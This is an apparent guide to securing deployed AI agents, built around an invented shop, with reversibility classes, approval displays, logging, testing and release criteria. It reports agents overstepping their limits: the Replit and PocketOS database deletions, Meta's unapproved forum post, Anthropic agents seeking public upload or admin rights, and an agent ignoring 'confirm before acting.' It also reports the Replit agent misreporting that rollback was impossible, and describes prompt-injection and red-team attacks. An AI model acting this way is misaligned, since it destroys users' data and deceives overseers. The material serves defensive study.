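Rate limits don't help when a single call can destroy a whole database. In 2025 and 2026, agents caused serious damage at several companies even though no attacker was involved.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The latent capability was the agent's access to production data from development. An engineer would normally have respected the freeze, but evidently no software enforced it.

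The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. Press reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own motives is poor evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

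On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database and gives its own account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). While working on an unrelated task, the agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete the volume, or storage disk, that held the database.

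Here the latent capability was immediate deletion. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted it at once. This made sense while most of the API's callers were scripts running commands a programmer had chosen in advance. The call also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

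Railway's documentation had already described the difference between deleting a volume through the API and deleting it in the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume deleted on April 13, a Railway employee told another customer that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour period applied only to dashboard deletions.

Meta's case in March 2026 is less direct. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer there without approval, although only the engineer was meant to see it. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorized to access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity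 rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

The latent capability was posting to the forum, which is fairly safe when engineers check their answers first. Meta's spokesperson fairly pointed out that the agent did nothing else and that a person could have given the same bad advice, so this case is weaker evidence about agents than the two deletions. Tighter limits on the agent's login wouldn't have prevented the exposure, because the employee made the change using their own access rights.

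Near misses suggest that such behavior isn't confined to a few badly configured systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions by the company's internal agents that an automated check blocked. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic was promoting the check but had no reason to invent embarrassing mistakes by its own agents.

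### Sorting actions by what can be undone

Before deciding where to add delays or approvals, a company has to know which actions it can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for calls such as sending information to outsiders. A call belongs in R1, exact restoration, only if it meets three conditions:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made before the call.
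- The person or program responsible can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

R2 covers actions that someone can reverse closely enough for the responsible person to accept the remaining difference. The class can depend on the values in a call as well as the function, and an unrecognized call counts as R4.

The shop's `change_email` can fail the three conditions even though the shop can write the old address back. If a thief has already received a password reset at the new address, he has acted on the change, and restoring the old address doesn't recover what he took. `export_customers` changes nothing in the database, but once a stranger has seen the customer list, the shop can't undo the disclosure. The shop should therefore treat a function that only reads data as irreversible if the result could reach the wrong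 person.

Restoring an earlier state can also cause harm. In tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that putting back a saved copy erased edits a colleague had made after the agent's change. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve the conflict when they overlapped.

Sorting tools takes judgment. The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools and put 115 of the 203 that did more than read in R4. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. The shop would have to settle those questions for its own functions.

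Developers can make an action reversible more easily when building the tool than after something has gone wrong. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, requires each tool to have prepare, execute and reverse steps. The prepare step saves what a reversal will need, such as a copy of a database about to be deleted. The execute step makes the change, and the reverse step can restore the earlier state. External email and payments have no reverse step, so the system holds them back until agents earlier in its order have finished.

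### Comparing four safeguards

| Safeguard | When it works | How it fails | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a change takes effect | Someone can cancel the change in time | Nobody notices during the wait | Everyone waits |
| Notice to the old contact address | The owner still reads messages there | The thief controls that mailbox, or the owner ignores the notice | Almost none |
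| Recoverable deletion | The company keeps a copy for long enough | The deletion takes a route that the safeguard doesn't cover | None, but data remains stored for longer |
| Human approval | The reviewer has the facts and time to judge | The reviewer approves out of habit | The request waits for an employee |

Delays and notices work best together, because the owner has to know about a change to stop it and may be too late if it has already taken effect. The notice also has to go somewhere that whoever makes the change doesn't control. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a notice whenever someone recovers an account or adds a new way to sign in. It must go to every electronic address stored in the account and explain what to do if the recipient didn't make the request. If the only stored address is the one that received the recovery code, NIST also requires a letter, because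 a thief with access to that mailbox could delete the email.

Recoverable deletion is the least burdensome safeguard for customers, but it covers only the ways of deleting data that its designers considered. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had run a command that deletes a group of tables asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the two cases were very different. Railway's safeguard applied when someone deleted a volume, but this command had deleted tables inside a volume that still existed.

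Only approval or a delay can prevent a disclosure. Approval works because it comes before the call. A delay works for a scheduled export, but not for an answer that a customer expects within seconds. The shop's agent needs neither, because it has no function that can disclose another customer's data.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't show carelessness. To test how carefully people check, the company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

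Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since they had nothing at risk at the start either.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

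Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

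Participants who reviewed all 18 actions individually blocked more of the excessive ones than participants with standing rules did, and slightly more than an automated reviewer did. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but Yan's participants made only 18 decisions and should have refused more than a third of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request among many harmless ones. A support desk is more like Anthropic's test, unless the company sends its reviewers only the doubtful cases.

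### What an approver must see

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to fill `report.csv` with raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the permission prompt doesn't show what is in the file.

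The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, with a different amount of information for each group of 20:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
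| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimate was also compatible with no difference. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Stating the combined effect didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where each of the two fuller displays led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

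When the shop's agent passes on the customer who closed her old card and wants her $80 on a new one, the employee who decides should see:

1. What the customer asked for, in her own words.
2. The order, amount and card in the pending call, taken from the runtime and not from the model's summary.
3. The rule that stopped the call.
4. Earlier refunds on the order and recent changes to the account.
5. The combined effect, such as "This sends $80 to a card never used here, two hours after the account's password changed."
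6. Whether the shop could get the money back.

The approval should cover only those values, so the runtime has to ask again if the model changes the amount or the card. The employee who approves must also be someone other than the requester, because in the ServiceNow attack the agent asked the attacker to confirm.

The shop should keep approval requests rare enough for employees to read. If an employee approves the same kind of request every day, the software shouldn't treat that as standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference, and they recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

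Software has to make an agent wait for confirmation, because the agent may ignore an instruction to do so. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Tracing a call to its requester

Because the shop's old support API sees only the service account, its log can't show who asked for a stolen refund. A useful entry for one refund might look like this:

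```text
time        2026-12-03 14:31:07 UTC
requester   customer 48213, session 9f2c, from 203.0.113.7
agent       shop-agent, version 12
request     chat 5510, message 4
call        issue_refund(order=7730, amount=80)
decision    allowed by rule "original card, total up to $100"
approver    none
effect      refunded on order 7730: 0 -> 80
```

The session connects the call to a particular sign-in, which matters if a thief was using the customer's account. NIST similarly recommends recording the network address or device when someone adds a new way to sign in. The chat message lets an investigator check whether the customer asked for the refund or whether text from elsewhere led the model to request it. The shop would need the old value to correct its records. If an agent passes part of a task to another agent, both should log the same request number.

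The runtime and the API should write these entries, not the model. Hossain and colleagues' recorder likewise captures an agent's calls and their effects, not the agent's own description of them. The agent's login should have no right to change or delete the log. Because the log contains personal data, it should refer to the chat instead of copying it and should never contain a full card number.

Even a complete log shortens an attack only if a person or program monitors it. The shop could set an alarm at 60 email changes in 24 hours, twice the ordinary number and well below the cap of 100. Busy days will cause some false alarms. One attempt to call `export_customers` with the agent's login is enough reason for an alarm, because the agent should never call it. Whoever is on duty needs permission to disable the agent's login immediately, including at weekends, or the shop can't count on stopping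 an attack within two days.

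## Testing the deployment before and after release

The first tests of an agent should leave the model out. Testers assume that somebody will eventually get the model to request any possible call, so they replace the model with a few lines of code that return a fixed tool call and watch what the rest of the system does. If the runtime denies the call based on the call's values and the customer's session, no wording in the chat can change that. Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed call to test LangChain because it gives the same result on every run, whereas a model might request the attacker's account in one run and not in the next.

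### Sending forbidden calls

The shop can run these tests on a copy of its systems with two invented customers, Ana and Ben. One test could look like this:

```python
def test_refund_on_another_customers_order():
    before = money_refunded(BENS_ORDER)
    result = runtime.execute(
        session=ANAS_SESSION,
        call=("issue_refund", {"order": BENS_ORDER, "amount": 30}),
    )
    assert result.denied
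    assert money_refunded(BENS_ORDER) == before
```

Software can return an error after it has already sent a payment, so testers should check the payment records as well as the software's reply.

Suppose Ana has paid $120 for one order. The list for her session could include these calls, with the test data reset before each one:

| Call | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `export_customers` | Deny, and raise an alarm |
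| `change_email` with a new address | Deny |
| `list_orders` with Ben's customer ID added | Deny, or return only Ana's orders |
| `issue_refund`, her order, $101 | Deny |
| `issue_refund`, her order, an amount of NaN or −$5 | Deny |
| `issue_refund`, her order, $80, twice at the same moment | Pay once |
| `issue_refund`, her order, $30 | Pay to the original card |

The list needs calls that should succeed, because a runtime that denied everything would pass all the other tests.

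Testers should also switch off one rule at a time and confirm that the matching test now fails. If the $101 refund still doesn't go through with the $100 limit off, something else is blocking it, perhaps a mistyped order number, and the test has never checked the limit.

They should then send the same calls straight to the support API with the agent's own credentials, in case an attacker finds a way around the runtime. They can also try expired tokens and tokens issued for a different service.

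### Two test customers

Y-Security's *02 API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a guide for security testers, recommends creating a record, such as a purchase order, with one account and trying to access it with another. It lists reading, changing and deleting the record as separate tests. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* explains that having two accounts saves testers from guessing the names of other people's records. It also suggests using accounts with different privileges, so the shop should add a test account for a support employee and check that Ana can't use the employee's functions.

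An agent can also mix up customers in ways an ordinary API test won't detect. If a programmer stores "the current customer" in memory that all conversations share, Ana may see Ben's orders, but only when both are chatting at once. The shop should therefore test both conversations at the same time. It can put an unusual word in each customer's records, say "heron" for Ana and "walnut" for Ben, and have software search every reply and tool result in Ana's session for "walnut".

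### Attackers who adapt

Testing the conversation makes sense once the code has passed its tests, because before then a successful attack may only reveal a missing check that a simpler test would have found in seconds.

Testing a deployment against a fixed list of attacks isn't enough, because it can miss attacks tailored to the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an older Claude model, from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Trying each attack only once can also understate the risk. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

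CAISI also recommends reporting results for each harmful action, because an average can hide the result that matters most. The shop should record the actions the model attempted separately from those that were carried out, because frequent attempts show how much the shop relies on its code to block them.

Testers can sometimes use a harmless goal. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, counted an attack as successful if it made a model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task. Harmless goals reveal whether a model follows instructions hidden in a document. A test that attempts theft can miss this weakness, because the model may refuse only because it recognizes theft.

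The shop should give its testers the function list, the policy and the source code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testers often miss bugs when they have limited access or resources, so finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

### What outside testers have found

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), published in July by the security company Akamai, demonstrates how a fictional AI travel agent, Varda, could be made to call `book_flight` and issue a confirmed ticket without a payment. Varda's instructions said to book only after a successful payment, but false evidence in the conversation led the model to treat the payment as successful. The flight server required a transaction number but never compared it with the payment records.

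That comparison would have stopped the attack. The check should also confirm that the payment came from this customer, covers the price and hasn't already been used for another ticket. A tester could have found the flaw by sending `book_flight` an invented transaction number, without knowing how to deceive a model. The payment check doesn't require an AI firewall like the one Akamai sells.

Rein Security tested a live product, the shopping assistant of a major retailer. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein found the exploit chain on March 12, 2026 and reported it the next day. The retailer still hadn't fixed it when Rein published its findings on July 16. The chain began with the product comparison function, which could fetch pages from outside websites, and Rein says it used the chain to run its own code in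 the agent's backend. The assistant was meant to keep conversations to shopping, but the app's search field had weaker filtering than its chat window.

An approved list of websites would have blocked the outside pages. Rein's most serious claim calls for a different safeguard, preventing text from a customer or a web page from running as code. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't confirm the findings. It also has a commercial interest in them. It argues that filters on prompts and replies are inadequate, and Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, reports on its fundraising three months later. Its point about the search field is still useful, and the shop should test every place where text can reach its agent, including search boxes and delivery notes.

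Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a support desk that the security company built as a target for a hacking exercise. Customers were supposed to have access only to their own tickets, but they could add notes to other people's, where the agent might read them. Checking who owned a ticket before allowing a note would have prevented this, and the test with two customers would have shown that the check was missing. The testers also found a service that exposed secret keys, which let them take on the role of a support agent and compromise other customers' accounts. Keeping the keys off any service that customers could reach would have prevented that. Because the support desk was built to be breakable, the exercise shows how such flaws combine but isn't evidence of how common they are.

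### Dividing the testing effort

Like the exposed keys, the flaws that consultants at SRLabs found in a large organization's live assistant had little to do with language models. Rehme, Piontek and Marx report in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* that the assistant's server was running in debug mode, which shows programmers detailed error reports. Anyone on the internet could trigger a report that contained the administrator's password. The administrator's page gave access to every conversation, the agent's settings and users' login tokens. One token opened a company directory with millions of employee accounts. Turning off debug mode would have stopped the attack at its first step, and a second login factor for administrators would have made the password insufficient. The organization has since fixed the problems.

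Rehme and colleagues argue that the worst flaws in AI assistants often lie in this surrounding software, because companies rush to release assistants and concentrate on the model. One case can't show how often this is true, and SRLabs sells such reviews. But the WorkOS incident also began with a public API and a predictable credential. Another reason to test ordinary software early is that an attacker with an administrator's password can bypass the policy check, the tokens and the model.

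If the shop has ten days for testing, it could spend three on server settings, credentials and exposed services, four on forbidden calls and the two customers, and three on conversations. This split is a judgment, and the right one depends on how much the code enforces. The shop's agent can do little harm even when someone deceives it, but a research assistant that could post private files on public websites needs far more conversation testing.

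### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run *n* independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95% of such test runs would have produced at least one failure.

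By this rule, ScopeGate's 48 prepared attacks would support a failure rate below about 6%, and its 29 adaptive ones a rate below about 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. With fewer tests, a bad system can easily pass. For example, an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 tests without a failure.

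Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high. Against a thief with 500 attempts, a model would need a rate of one failure in 50,000, and supporting that rate would take 150,000 independent tests without a failure. Few companies could run that many tests, which is another reason to put such checks in code.

The bound also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for drug trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For the shop, looking thoroughly again means inspecting the payment records.

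If each test could reveal several kinds of failure, the bound for all of them together is wider. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version for *M* kinds, ln(M/0.05)/n. With five kinds, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6, so the shop would need about 4,600 clean tests to support a rate below 0.1% for each.

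### Why hand-picked attacks don't fit the rule

The 3/n rule assumes that testers draw their tests at random from the situations the system will face. Hand-picked attacks include only what the testers thought of, so if thieves use a trick that isn't on the list, 3,000 clean results don't show how often it works. Kaur argues formally that a failure can be very rare among the test inputs and very common in real use, so without evidence linking the two, a clean test puts no limit on the real rate.

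Similar attacks aren't independent either. When testers write ten versions of one trick, a system that resists the first will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of versions of each trick and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 3,000 tests count for about as much as 1,600 independent ones.

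Adaptive attacks reduce the number of independent trials much further. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. ScopeGate's 29 adaptive attempts came from a single run, so even the 10% bound is too low. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Treating those attacks as independent would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, which is far too low because they were adaptive too.

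For code without randomness, testers should check that the tests cover every rule and the values on each side of every limit, rather than count the tests. Repeating a test adds nothing, because a policy check that denies a $101 refund once will deny the same call every time under the same conditions.

For conversations, better attackers can be more useful than extra tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team fails in one campaign, the odds that the system is safe go up ninefold. But if the team would break a safe system 85% of the time, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, and a company has to estimate its own. The shop can begin by asking its testers to attack a copy with the checks switched off. If they can't break that copy, their failure to break the real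 system is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### When to test again

The tests with fixed calls are cheap enough to run automatically every night and after every change to the code. Other tests should follow particular changes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Conversations, with time for attackers to adapt |
| A new or changed function | Forbidden calls, the two customers, and sequences that include the function |
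| A new credential, or wider rights for an old one | Every forbidden call, sent straight to the API with that credential |
| A new group of users | Access between the new group and existing customers, and conversations |
| A new source of text for the model | Instructions hidden in that source |
| No change for three months | Conversations, with the latest attack methods |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once, and more capable models weren't consistently harder to deceive. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, so they make a good starting set for testing a replacement model.

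The last row is necessary because attackers improve even if the shop changes nothing. Kurakin and colleagues searched for attacks with teams of AI agents that shared notes. When they gave the teams a more capable model, every target became easier to break.

To compare results before and after a change, the shop should use the same attacks, number of attempts and scoring rules each time. If it gives attackers ten attempts against the old model and 50 against the new one, a higher success rate may only reflect the extra attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the tests measured different things. The shop should also run fresh adaptive attacks, but separately from this comparison.

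### Acceptance criteria for the shop

The shop could release its agent when all of these are true:

1. Debug mode is off, outsiders can't reach the support API, and the agent's login works only for the functions on its list.
2. The runtime and the API deny every forbidden call and complete every permitted one. Each test fails when testers switch off its rule.
3. In 100 pairs of simultaneous conversations, nothing of Ben's appears in Ana's session or the reverse, and neither can change the other's records.
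4. Three testers, working separately for two days each, have broken a copy without the checks. Against the real system, none of them obtains anything beyond refunds on their own orders, to the original card and within the $100 limit.
5. The agent wrongly refuses no more than three of 300 ordinary requests.
6. An attempt to call `export_customers` sets off the alarm, and the person on duty disables the agent's login within 15 minutes, even on a Sunday.
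7. The log identifies the right requester for every test call.

One failure under any of the first four should stop the release, because it would mean a check is missing or broken. The fifth allows some errors, since a customer the agent wrongly refuses can still reach an employee. If the shop draws the 300 requests at random from last year's support records, three errors would put the true rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. But people may ask a chat window for different things than they asked for on the phone, so the shop should repeat the measurement with real conversations.

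The company could first open the agent to 5,000 of its 500,000 customers and have an employee review 300 randomly chosen conversations in the first month. The employee should look for honest customers whom the agent turned away and for refunds it paid for stories that nobody at the support desk would have believed.
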